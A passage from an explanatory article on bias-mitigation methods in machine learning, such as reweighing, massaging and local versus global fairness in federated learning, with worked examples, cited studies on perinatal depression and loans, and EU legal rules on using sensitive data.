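If staff overlooked 80 depressed Black women, reweighing moves the Black women's rate towards its true value. If the records are accurate, reweighing makes the model underestimate the risk for White women, so the hospital will miss more of those who are depressed. The hospital can't tell from its records which case is true, because the data are the same in both.

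Even when the records do miss cases, reweighing corrects only half of the error in this example, and it lowers the White women's rate, which was correct. This happens because reweighing keeps the overall positive rate fixed, and that rate is too low when a hospital overlooks depressed patients.

Deciding between the explanations requires evidence from outside the records. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to their claims under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Among women who reported symptoms of depression in the survey, 44.5% of the White women and 27.2% of the Black women had a recorded diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder. If symptoms were equally common in both groups, the claims would show about 61% as many cases among Black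 women as among White women, close to the ratio in the example.

More screening may not be enough to correct such records. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (Ryckman, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examined 79,992 deliveries in Indiana and found that Black, Hispanic and Asian women had 23% to 39% higher odds of being screened than White women, but 40% to 84% lower odds of a recorded diagnosis. The study did not compare women with the same symptoms, so its figures alone don't prove that doctors missed cases. The Michigan study is stronger evidence because every woman in its comparison had reported symptoms.

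Some evidence also suggests that the true rates differ, in the opposite direction from the diagnoses. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used results for 19,430 patients from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that screens all patients for depression after a live birth. The odds of screening positive were 38% to 47% higher for racial and ethnic minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients. A 2026 review, *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality*, cites a study of 655 women in which Black women had more than twice the odds of early depressive symptoms. But Ionescu and colleagues describe the true rates as debated, and questionnaires can be biased too. Wong and colleagues cite research in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent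 diagnoses.

The choice of label can determine which group reweighing helps. Reweighing tends to raise Black women's predicted risk when the labels are diagnoses and to lower it when they are screening results.

One possible fix is to calculate the weights from an outside estimate of the true rate. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, tried this at an American medical centre where the recorded rate of postpartum depression among non-White patients was less than half the rate among White patients. They suspected that the records reflected treatment rather than illness, so in some versions of their model they based the weights on a published rate of one in seven for all patients. This assumes that the groups' true rates are equal.

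In the 2019 data, a model trained without race or weights detected 94% of recorded cases. It detected 66% with weights based on the recorded rate, and 71% or 72% with weights based on the published rate. The hospital team preferred the unweighted model because they considered a missed patient worse than an unnecessary offer of support. But the AUC barely changed, so the models ranked patients about equally well. The weighted models flagged roughly 9% or 10% of patients at the chosen cut-off and the unweighted model flagged 13%, so a lower cut-off might have recovered many of the lost detections. The detection rates also exclude women whose depression nobody recorded.

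### More missed cases in the higher-rate group

Ionescu and colleagues studied the case where the labels are accurate. They used simulated data, so they knew who was truly positive. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they simulated 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and true rate. They trained six types of classifier on 70% of the people, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the rest.

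The largest harm occurred when the group with the higher true rate was a minority. This group made up 20% of the people and had a rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. With logistic regression, reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

The gap in false negative rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about 74% of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The majority's rate fell only from 41% to 39%. Reporting only the gap would make this result look like a success.

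Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier. In a population of 10,000, reweighing adds about 16 missed cases among the 2,000 minority members and removes about 17 among the 8,000 majority members. False alarms fall in the minority and rise in the majority. These changes nearly cancel out in the total, but the effect per person is much larger in the smaller group.

Reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate with all six classifiers, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree had the worst outcome in one respect, because the majority gained almost nothing. Its false negative rates for the two groups were almost equal before reweighing. Reweighing raised the minority's rate by 4.3 points and hardly changed the majority's.

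*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for reaching parity by making a group worse off. It looks for this in standard examples from the guides to two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, and finds drops in performance. It cautions, however, that a drop alone does not prove levelling down.

Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the same thing can happen with real patients. Without weights, their models flagged minority patients more often than White patients, by 23.8 points on average, and had a false negative rate 18.4 points lower for them. Reweighing reduced these differences to about 2 points each. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing may put minority patients at a disadvantage again, since their depression is more likely to go undiagnosed elsewhere.

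One can also defend the reweighed models. Before reweighing, the models were more likely to miss depressed White patients, so someone who wants equal false negative rates should count the change as an improvement. In the simulation, too, the minority started with the lower false negative rate. Whether the minority should lose some of that advantage depends on how much the hospital values equality relative to finding cases, and on what happens to the patients outside the model. Sometimes the law decides this, as it did for European car insurers.

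### Why the smaller group moves most

For logistic regression, the size of the effect can be calculated from the groups' rates. The model works with log-odds, defined as logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If it includes group membership as a feature, its prediction for a person in group g with features x is

logit P(Y = 1 | x, g) = a(g) + b · x

where a(g) is a starting level for the group and b contains the effects of the other features.

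Reweighing multiplies the group's positive records by one weight, W(g, +), and its negative records by another, W(g, −). This multiplies the odds of a positive label by W(g, +) / W(g, −), whatever a person's other features are. Each weight is the overall rate of a label divided by its rate in the group, so

W(g, +) / W(g, −) = (overall odds) / (group's odds)

Taking logarithms gives the change in the group's log-odds:

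shift = logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate)

The shift is the same for everyone in the group, so only a(g) changes. In the case with the minority at 13.5% and the majority at 10%, the overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%, and the shifts are

- minority: logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26
- majority: logit(0.107) − logit(0.10) = −2.12 + 2.20 = +0.08

The minority moves further because the overall rate is an average in which the majority counts four times as much. It therefore lies close to the majority's own rate. The table shows how the size of the higher-rate group affects the result:

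| Higher-rate group's share of the data | True rates | Its shift | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% and 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% and 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% and 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The two middle rows have similar shifts but different rises, because the rise also depends on how many of a group's positive cases lie near the cut-off.

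A shift of −0.26 lowers an estimated risk of 50% to about 43%. To stay above the 50% cut-off, a member of the minority needs a risk of about 57% under the unweighted model, while a member of the majority needs only 48%. In this model, reweighing has the same effect as a stricter cut-off for the minority and a slightly looser one for the majority. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid separate cut-offs, but reweighing can introduce them implicitly when the classifier can use group membership.

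The same calculation explains why reweighing only halved the disparity in the predictions. In the simulation, belonging to the higher-rate group raised a person's log-odds by 0.7. The two shifts together remove 0.34 of this, leaving about half.

The formula holds for large samples, provided the logistic model fits the data and has no penalty on its parameters. In the simulation, the other features were unrelated to group membership, so the models could tell the groups apart only if they knew each person's group. Hospitals often remove race from their models, but real data contain proxies for it, so the correction would probably fall on anyone whose features resemble the group's, including members of other groups. Ionescu and colleagues tested only a few rates, one protected attribute and one cut-off of 50%, and they didn't compare reweighing with other methods. Their data contained no wrong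 labels, so the results aren't evidence against reweighing where a group's cases are missing from the records.

They advise checking each group's size and rate before reweighing. If the aim is equal false negative rates, they suggest methods that target those rates directly, such as separate cut-offs for each group.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Often a gap between groups is only partly justified, so removing all of it or none of it would be wrong. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) propose removing only the part that a legitimate attribute does not explain. They call such an attribute explanatory, and it must be related to both the protected attribute and the outcome.

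Their example is a university with two programmes. Medicine is harder to get into and more popular with women, and within each programme women have a lower acceptance rate than men:

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |

Overall, 41% of the men and 19% of the women get in, a disparity of 22 points. To find the explained part, Žliobaitė and colleagues ask what the gap would be if each programme treated men and women alike. They set the fair acceptance rate for a programme e halfway between the men's rate and the women's:

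P*(+ | e) = (P(+ | e, man) + P(+ | e, woman)) / 2

This gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part is then

explained = Σ (P(e | man) − P(e | woman)) × P*(+ | e)

where the sum runs over the programmes and P(e | man) is the share of men who apply to programme e. Here it is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points. The remaining 10 points are what the correction should remove.

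With a little algebra, the remainder becomes

remainder = Σ ½ (P(e | man) + P(e | woman)) × (P(+ | e, man) − P(+ | e, woman))

This is an average of the gaps within the programmes. In the example both gaps are 10 points, so the average is too.

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women more often applied to departments that were hard for anyone to get into, which can explain the whole gap. A comparison within departments found a small bias in women's favour.

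The halfway rate assumes that prejudice adds as much to men's scores as it subtracts from women's. The obvious alternative is each programme's actual acceptance rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this because medicine's rate is low partly because of prejudice against its many female applicants. Keeping that rate would turn a penalty for being a woman into a penalty for applying to medicine. However, the halfway rates require medicine to accept 30 more people and computer science 30 fewer, which may be impossible if each programme has a fixed number of places.

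### Correcting each stratum separately

Žliobaitė and colleagues remove the remainder by dividing the data into strata, groups of people with the same value of the explanatory attribute, and correcting each stratum separately. Local massaging trains a ranker in each stratum and changes the labels of borderline people until both sexes have the halfway rate. In medicine, 40 rejected women become "accepted" and 10 accepted men become "rejected". In computer science, the labels of 10 rejected women and 40 accepted men change.

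Local preferential sampling copies and deletes borderline records instead. Among the women who applied to medicine, it should delete 40 rejected applicants and copy 40 accepted ones. The published pseudocode halves these numbers, so it would remove only half of the remainder.

The next table compares the result with what happens if the university insists on equal overall rates while keeping the same average rate in each programme:

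| Acceptance rate | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Correction within strata | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Equal overall rates | 26% | 14% | 46% | 34% | 30% | 30% |

Equal overall rates would give women a 12-point advantage in both programmes. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this reverse discrimination, and they found it when they tested ordinary massaging and preferential sampling on the census income data. It was strongest with marital status as the explanatory attribute and weaker with age or working hours. The local methods reduced a decision tree's unexplained gap to nearly zero for almost every choice of attribute and lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. They did less well on the Dutch census data, where few features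 are strongly related to sex.

*Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) reports less favourable results for local massaging and local preferential sampling. Of the 376 subgroups in the census income data, 97 still showed discrimination after massaging and 108 after preferential sampling. In the Dutch data, the numbers were 4 and 8 out of 12. One reason is that correcting the data within one set of strata can disturb the balance within another. The paper instead uses a causal model of the data to choose which attributes to hold constant together.

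Holding several attributes constant quickly produces very small strata. In the extreme case, every person is unique, so no one can be compared with anyone else and the measured unexplained gap is zero. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to group similar people, leaving out the features most closely related to sex. With 5 to 16 clusters, the local methods still removed the unexplained gap, while the ordinary methods overcorrected.

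Stratifying on even a single attribute can leave only one group in a stratum. Among the ten job applicants, no man applied for an education job, so there is no men's acceptance rate to compare with the women's rate of zero. The formula therefore gives no way to tell whether a man would have been rejected too.

### Who decides which attributes are legitimate

The data can't show which attributes are legitimate explanations for a gap between groups. In the census income data, the relationship feature explains much of the income gap between men and women, but accepting "husband" and "wife" as explanations comes close to explaining the gap by sex itself. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) also rejects relationship as an explanation for differences in monthly salaries but accepts working hours.

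Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to the law or to experts in the field to decide which attributes can justify a difference between groups. They describe a court case about a large consultancy that turned down job candidates with criminal records. Criminal records were correlated with race, and the court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction, though a fact about the candidate, was not relevant to the screening.

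Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, start from the law instead of a fairness measure. They translate the principles of anti-discrimination law in the United Kingdom and related legal systems into a formal framework for automated decisions. This gives the choice a firmer basis, but an organisation operating in several countries may have to choose more than once.

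*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) argues that a claim that a decision is free of discrimination is incomplete until it names the attributes that may affect the outcome. Its example is the legal dispute over whether a ban on sex discrimination also protects gay people. Suppose an employer rejects a woman because she is attracted to women. She was treated worse because of her sex if she is compared with a man who is attracted to women, but not if she is compared with a gay man, whom the employer would also reject. The answers differ because the first comparison holds constant the sex a person is attracted to, while the second holds sexual orientation constant.

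A seemingly legitimate attribute may also result from earlier unfairness. If a university gives few places to the programmes that women prefer, the formula counts the resulting gap as explained. Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that all the unfairness in the data comes from direct use of the protected attribute.

That assumption would be risky for postpartum depression. Wong and colleagues use earlier psychiatric medication as a predictor, but White patients in their data were more likely than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients to have been prescribed it before the birth, which may reflect better access to care. Although medication seems a reasonable explanation for a difference in risk, a hospital that treated it as a legitimate one could leave in place part of the gap that unequal care had created.

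## Which steps need all the records in one place

The methods all take a pooled dataset as input, but they differ greatly in how much of it they use. The table gives the least that each one needs from the whole population, assuming that every party can process its own records:

| Method | Needed from the whole population |
|---|---|
| Deleting the protected attribute | Nothing |
| Suppression | Each feature's correlation with the protected attribute |
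| Reweighing and uniform sampling | The four cell totals |
| Massaging | The four cell totals, a ranker trained on everyone, and one ordered list each of promotion and demotion candidates |
| Preferential sampling | The four cell totals, a ranker trained on everyone, and an ordered list for each cell |

Deletion only requires the parties to agree on which column to drop. Suppression requires more coordination because the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute in one party's records may not be the most correlated overall.

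Reweighing needs four totals because its formula contains only N, N(s), N(y) and N(s, y), and the first three are sums of cells. Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFairFL*, define the total for a cell as a sum over all parties, which amounts to

C(s, y) = C₁(s, y) + C₂(s, y) + … + C_K(s, y)

where K is the number of parties and C₁(s, y) is the number of records in that cell at party 1. Four totals are enough for ten records or ten million, and they include nobody's features. The parties do have to add up counts, though. Averaging their disparities or their finished weights gives the wrong answer, as the examples below show.

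Uniform sampling uses the same totals. Each party multiplies its own cell sizes by the global weights and draws that many of its own records from each cell. Together, the draws reach the target sizes, apart from rounding. A party with very few records can round at random. For example, it can include a record with a weight of 1.5 either once or twice, with equal probability.

### Why ranking is harder to divide

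Massaging can calculate M, the number of labels to change in each list, from the four totals. Choosing the people is the difficult part.

Whether the ranker needs pooled records depends on its type. A naive Bayes ranker works from counts, which the parties could also add up, although it uses many more than the four counts for the combinations of group and label. A nearest-neighbour ranker needs the records themselves, because the records most similar to a person's may be held by another party.

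Even with a shared ranker, a party can't tell from its own list whether its best promotion candidate is among the top M overall. It needs the cutoff score for the combined list, and finding that score requires comparing candidates from every party.

The ten job applicants show what happens if the parties massage their data separately. Suppose one office has the records of the odd-numbered applicants and another has the even-numbered ones, and both use the scores from the original ranker:

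| | Odd-numbered | Even-numbered | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Women hired | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| M before rounding | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Promoted | No. 7 (40%) | No. 6 (2%) | No. 7 (40%) |
| Demoted | No. 1 or 3 (98%) | No. 4 (69%) | No. 4 (69%) |

Each office rounds M up to 1, so together they make two exchanges instead of one. After these, four of the five women and two of the five men have the label "hired", so the 40-point gap now favours women. The offices also change the labels of people far from the decision boundary, such as a woman with a score of 2% and a man with a score of 98%.

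Rounding matters less when parties are large, but it could cause hundreds of unnecessary label swaps across a thousand small parties. Parties of any size can relabel the wrong people, because a party with few borderline cases has to relabel clear ones while another party's borderline cases go unchanged.

### When every party calculates its own weights

*Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (Abay, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local reweighing, in which each party calculates weights from its own counts, from global reweighing, which uses all parties' counts. Local reweighing is attractive because the parties don't have to disclose anything about their data, but whether it removes the overall gap depends on how the groups are spread across the parties.

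Their example is a bank that can't move all its branches' records to one place because of the laws of different countries. One branch might be near a women's college and have mostly female customers. In an extreme version, one branch has records of 50 men, 40 of them approved for a loan, and another has records of 50 women, 20 of them approved. At each branch, everyone belongs to the same group, so N(s) = N and N(s, y) = N(y). The formula then gives

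W = N × N(y) / (N × N(y)) = 1

for every record, and the 40-point gap stays. With the counts of both branches added together, the weights would be the same as for the ten job applicants, whose rates were also 80% and 40%, and they would remove the gap.

As Pentyala and colleagues explain, a phone usually has data about one person, and so about one group. Local reweighing then changes nothing. The same is true whenever each party corresponds to one value of the protected attribute. In Kamiran and Calders's example of inconsistent surveys, the aim was to remove the link between region and recorded anxiety. If each region's hospitals kept their own records, every local weight would be 1.

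Local weights can also fail when every party has both groups. Suppose two other branches have these records:

| | Branch A | Branch B | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 (40 approved) | 20 (2 approved) | 100 (42 approved) |
| Women | 20 (10 approved) | 80 (8 approved) | 100 (18 approved) |
| Approval rate | 50% | 10% | 30% |

Branch A approved half of the men and half of the women, and branch B approved a tenth of each. Neither branch has a disparity, so all the local weights are 1. Yet the bank as a whole approved 42% of the men and 18% of the women, a gap of 24 percentage points.

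One formula covers both examples. Local reweighing gives men and women at a party the same weighted approval rate, which is that party's overall rate. If no party has a group with an empty cell that needs more weight, the gap that remains across all parties is

remaining gap = Σ (P(k | man) − P(k | woman)) × P(+ | k)

where the sum runs over the parties, P(k | man) is the share of all men whose records are at party k, and P(+ | k) is the party's overall approval rate. For branches A and B, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 50% + (0.2 − 0.8) × 10% = 24 points. For the single-sex branches, it is 80% − 40% = 40 points.

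The remaining gap is zero if every party has the same mix of men and women, or if every party has the same approval rate. Local weights are then enough to balance the labels. This is roughly true when researchers divide a dataset at random among simulated parties. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) similarly finds that, for predictions, fairness at each party does not generally imply fairness overall, but that for certain measures, local fairness and the differences between the parties' data together limit how unfair the overall result can be.

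### One record with a weight of 70

Dividing the data also makes small cells more common. Zhou and Goel (2025), in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, split 5,278 COMPAS records among four simulated parties, using a random procedure with a setting that controls how uneven the split is. One very uneven split gave a party these records:

| | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
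| One label | 233 | 86 |
| The other label | 1,341 | 1 |

The single record gets a local weight of 87 × 1,342 / (1,661 × 1), or about 70. It accounts for 81% of its group's total weight at that party, so the party's model learns about this group mostly from one person. If all four parties add their counts together, the same record gets a weight of about 1.3.

A record that is alone in its cell does not always get an extreme weight. Two of the other parties also had cells with only one record, but the local weights there are about 4.3 and 1.6, because the groups had only eight and three people. The remaining party had an empty cell, which reweighing cannot correct because there are no records to weight.

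Zhou and Goel did not use this split in their experiments, partly because they couldn't measure fairness at some parties. The split is artificial, but a hospital that treats few minority patients could have similar counts.

### Local weights treat differences between parties as justified

Reweighing within each party amounts to stratifying by party. It removes the gaps between men and women within each party but leaves any gap that arises because their records are spread differently across the parties. Whether it is right to leave that gap depends on why the parties' rates differ, as it did for explanatory attributes such as a university programme.

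Branch B might handle riskier loans, for example to new businesses, and apply the bank's normal standards to them. If the bank considers the type of loan a legitimate reason for the lower approval rate, there is nothing to correct, and global reweighing would create a new inequality. The table shows the weighted approval rates under each method:

| | Men, branch A | Women, branch A | Men, branch B | Women, branch B |
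|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Global weights | 37% | 66% | 6% | 18% |

Global weights give men and women the same overall rate of 30%, but only by favouring women at both branches. A model that can tell the branches apart could learn to favour women too.

Suppose instead that the bank set stricter standards at branch B because most of its customers were women. The branch is then a proxy for sex. Local reweighing would not correct for this, and the model could reproduce the whole 24-point gap. As with the hospital's depression diagnoses, the data can't show which explanation is true.

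Local reweighing can also leave too large a gap between groups when differences between the parties justify only part of it. It keeps each party's actual approval rate, whereas Žliobaitė and colleagues prefer the rate halfway between the two groups' rates. If the two programmes in their university example kept separate records and reweighed them locally, the remaining gap would be (0.2 − 0.8) × 17% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 43% = 15.6 percentage points, instead of the 12 that the choice of programme explains.

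Global weights, conversely, can miss gaps within each party's data. Suppose one branch approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, and another approves 20 of 50 men and 30 of 50 women. The overall rates are equal, so every global weight is 1, and a 20-point gap remains at each branch. Only local weights would correct it. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) makes the general point that correcting each party's data may not make the whole fair, and vice versa.

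Researchers call these two goals local and global fairness. In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), the parties are a city's health clinics, each serving one neighbourhood. Global fairness compares error rates between groups across the whole city, and local fairness compares them within each clinic. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) shows limits on how far a model can satisfy both at once, and formulates an optimisation problem that gives the best accuracy any federated method could reach for chosen levels of each.

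The choice of goal depends partly on who is responsible for the decisions. A bank is responsible for all its branches, including any gap between them, while independent hospitals are responsible mainly for their own patients. Zhou and Goel argue that parties may need different fairness measures and even different protected attributes, and they prefer to let each party correct the finished model. That suits independent organisations, but it leaves nobody responsible for a gap that appears only in the combined data.

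### Why the records stay apart

Pooling the records would avoid most of these difficulties, but often the parties can't or won't do it. Laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and HIPAA, which protects health information in the United States, restrict how organisations share personal data. A hospital also owes its patients confidentiality, and a bank has commercial reasons not to show its customer records to a competitor. Records on phones belong to millions of people who may not want to upload them.

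*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) also gives practical reasons for processing data where it is. Doing so uses the computing power of many devices and avoids sending large volumes of data to one server. The survey found 48 studies on fairness between groups in federated learning up to March 2025, the earliest from 2020.

Sharing only the four totals avoids most, but not all, of these barriers. A total over thousands of people reveals very little about any one of them, but a cell with one record may reveal that person's outcome to someone who knows who is in the data. On a phone with a single record, the four counts are three zeros and a one, which reveal the owner's group and label. Pentyala and colleagues describe this as the central conflict, because correcting bias requires the protected attribute of people at every party, while federated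 learning is meant to prevent the disclosure of such data.

The population may also be hard to define. Abay and colleagues note that a system may choose phones for a training round based on whether they are charging or have a good connection. These conditions can depend on people's working hours and income. If the totals come from all phones but only some take part in training, the weights may not balance the data the model learns from.

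### What European law allows

European law specifically permits some organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias. The AI Act of 2024 originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems, called deployers. One reason given is that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits can shut some groups out of services.

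The permission concerns "special categories" of personal data. The act defines these by reference to data protection law, including the GDPR, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act. The GDPR's list includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to use sex when reweighing loan data, but a special one to use ethnicity. A hospital may need a special basis even when it reweighs by age, because a label such as a depression diagnosis is health data.

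Using special categories under Article 4a must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
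- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition about other parties matters most here. Several independent hospitals could not use this permission to pool their patients' ethnicity records, even if only to correct bias. Each hospital could still use its own records to count its own cells. Whether the branches of one bank count as other parties probably depends on how the bank is organised. The GDPR has other grounds for using such data, such as a person's explicit consent, but consent can be difficult to get for old records.

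Strict necessity may also affect the choice of method. If reweighing with four totals corrects the bias well enough, an organisation would probably struggle to justify collecting individual ethnicity records to use massaging. The deletion rule creates a different problem, because an organisation needs group data again whenever it tests a new version of its model, and by then it may have had to delete the earlier data.

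According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The adopted text keeps the strict necessity test for everyone it covers.

The permission already applies, but providers of high-risk systems do not have to look for and correct harmful bias in their data until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For the organisations that the 2026 amendment added, the European Union created a permission but no duty to correct bias.

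### When nobody recorded the attribute

Permission to use group data does not help an organisation that never collected it. Wang and colleagues report that American creditors have to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about their race, religion or sex. Even when an organisation asks, some people leave their gender out of health surveys because they consider it private or irrelevant, and some job applicants withhold it when most people in the field are of the other sex. Wang and colleagues also report that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

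Parties that do record the attribute have to record it in the same way. If one hospital uses five ethnic categories and another uses two, they must agree on common groups before they can add anything up.

Partial data can mislead because people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. In the earlier example, the bank approved 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. If 15 of the 30 rejected women had not stated their sex, the known records would show approval rates of 80% for men and 57% for women, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 40. If the bank calculated weights from those records and gave the 15 unknown ones a weight of 1, the known records would show no gap after weighting, but the true gap across all 100 weighted records would still be 21 points.

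## Reweighing without pooling the records

Global reweighing needs only four totals, but a party's counts can still expose individuals. Three published procedures deal with this in different ways:

| Procedure | What each party sends besides model updates | Gap it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Local reweighing | Nothing | The gap within each party |
| Global reweighing with noisy counts | Its four counts, each with random noise added | The overall gap |
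| Global reweighing with secure computation | Its four counts, split into pieces that mean nothing separately | The overall gap |

Abay and colleagues, who proposed local reweighing, point out that it adds no communication and has no settings to tune.

### Adding noise to the counts

Abay and colleagues also proposed a global version, in which every party adds random noise to its counts before sending them. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the result hardly depends on any one record. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set R of possible results,

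P(result in R | first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in R | second dataset)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most about 11% at ε = 0.1, and by a factor of up to 2.7 at ε = 1.

For counts, the usual choice is Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of √2/ε. The procedure is then:

1. Each party counts its records in the four cells and adds Laplace noise to each count.
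2. The server adds up the noisy counts, calculates the weights with the usual formula and sends them to every party.
3. Each party attaches the weights to its own records, and federated training begins.

In step 3, a party should divide its weighted loss by its number of records, not by the sum of its weights. If the server then weights each party by its number of records when averaging, the training objective is the same as for reweighed pooled data.

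The drawback is that the noise accumulates. If K parties each add it, the standard deviation of a total is √(2K)/ε. These are the values for ε = 0.1:

| Parties | Noise added once to the total | Noise added by each party |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 447 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 14,142 |

The noise distorts the weights of small groups most. In a cell of 20,000 people, an error of 14 or 40 changes the weight by about 0.2% at most. In a cell of 20, an error of −14 reduces the count to six and more than triples the weight. If eight parties each add noise to a cell of 20, the total is zero or negative about 30% of the time, which leaves no usable weight.

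### Adding the noise only once

To add noise once, either someone has to know the exact total or the parties need a way to calculate with numbers that nobody can see. Secure multiparty computation allows such calculations, often through secret sharing, in which each party splits a number into random pieces and sends them to different servers.

Suppose two hospitals have 20 and 35 people in a cell, and all sums drop the hundreds, so that 220 becomes 20. Each hospital picks two pieces at random and chooses the third to make the sum right:

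| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum without hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's pieces | 57 | 81 | 82 | 20 |
| Hospital B's pieces | 12 | 40 | 83 | 35 |
| Each server's total | 69 | 21 | 65 | 55 |

No server can work out either hospital's count, but the three servers' totals add up to 55. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers. Servers can also multiply, divide and compare shared numbers, although this requires them to exchange messages.

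The PrivFairFL method by Pentyala and colleagues uses this to calculate the weights. The servers add up the parties' pieces, generate Laplace noise together and add it to the four totals. The noise is also split into pieces, so no server knows its value or can subtract it. The servers then calculate the weights and publish only those.

The noise is necessary because exact totals can reveal a party's data. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

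The calculation is fast, though its speed depends on whom the parties are willing to trust. In Pentyala and colleagues' tests, it took 0.02 seconds with three servers that all followed the rules, and up to 3.55 seconds with two servers that might cheat. The servers were in the same place, so a real system would be slower. In the basic three-server version, each server holds two of the three pieces, so any two could combine theirs and read every count. Independent organisations should therefore run the servers.

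The protection still has two gaps. First, the guarantee covers single records, but a phone may hold hundreds of records about its owner, and noise that hides one record can't hide them all. Second, the model updates can leak information. Pentyala and colleagues note that someone with the previous model and a party's new update may be able to infer a training record, so they also add noise during training, using a method called DP-SGD. Local reweighing sends the same updates, so it can leak information in the same way.

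### The first test

Abay and colleagues tested their methods on the census income data and COMPAS, using logistic regression and averaging three runs. When every party had a similar mix of people, local reweighing brought all four of their fairness measures into the range they considered acceptable on the census data, for both sex and race. On COMPAS, it did so for most of the measures. Predictive performance hardly changed.

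They then divided part of the census data between two parties of 3,735 people each, so that one group dominated at each party. Local reweighing still worked when the smaller group made up only 1% of a party's records. When each party had only one group, reweighing had almost no effect, because every weight was 1.

The success at 1% is surprising, since local weights still leave 96% of the gap in the combined labels. The way federated learning combines models probably explains it. After local reweighing, sex does not help predict income within either party, so each party's model does not use it. The average of the two models does not use it either, even though sex would still predict income if the weighted records were pooled. A party with no women, however, has no data from which its model could learn that sex is irrelevant.

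This effect may not be reliable. If parties combine their models after every small step, training comes close to training on the pooled records, where the gap remains. Abay and colleagues also dropped every feature except sex, race, age and education, which removed the strongest proxies for sex, such as the relationship feature.

For noisy counts, they divided the census data evenly among eight parties. The table shows men's rates minus women's, in percentage points, with the spread across runs. The second column is calculated from the formula above.

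| ε | Standard deviation of the noise in each total | Disparity | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3 | 5 ± 1 | −1 ± 1 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 ± 1 | 2 ± 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 ± 1 | 0 ± 2 |
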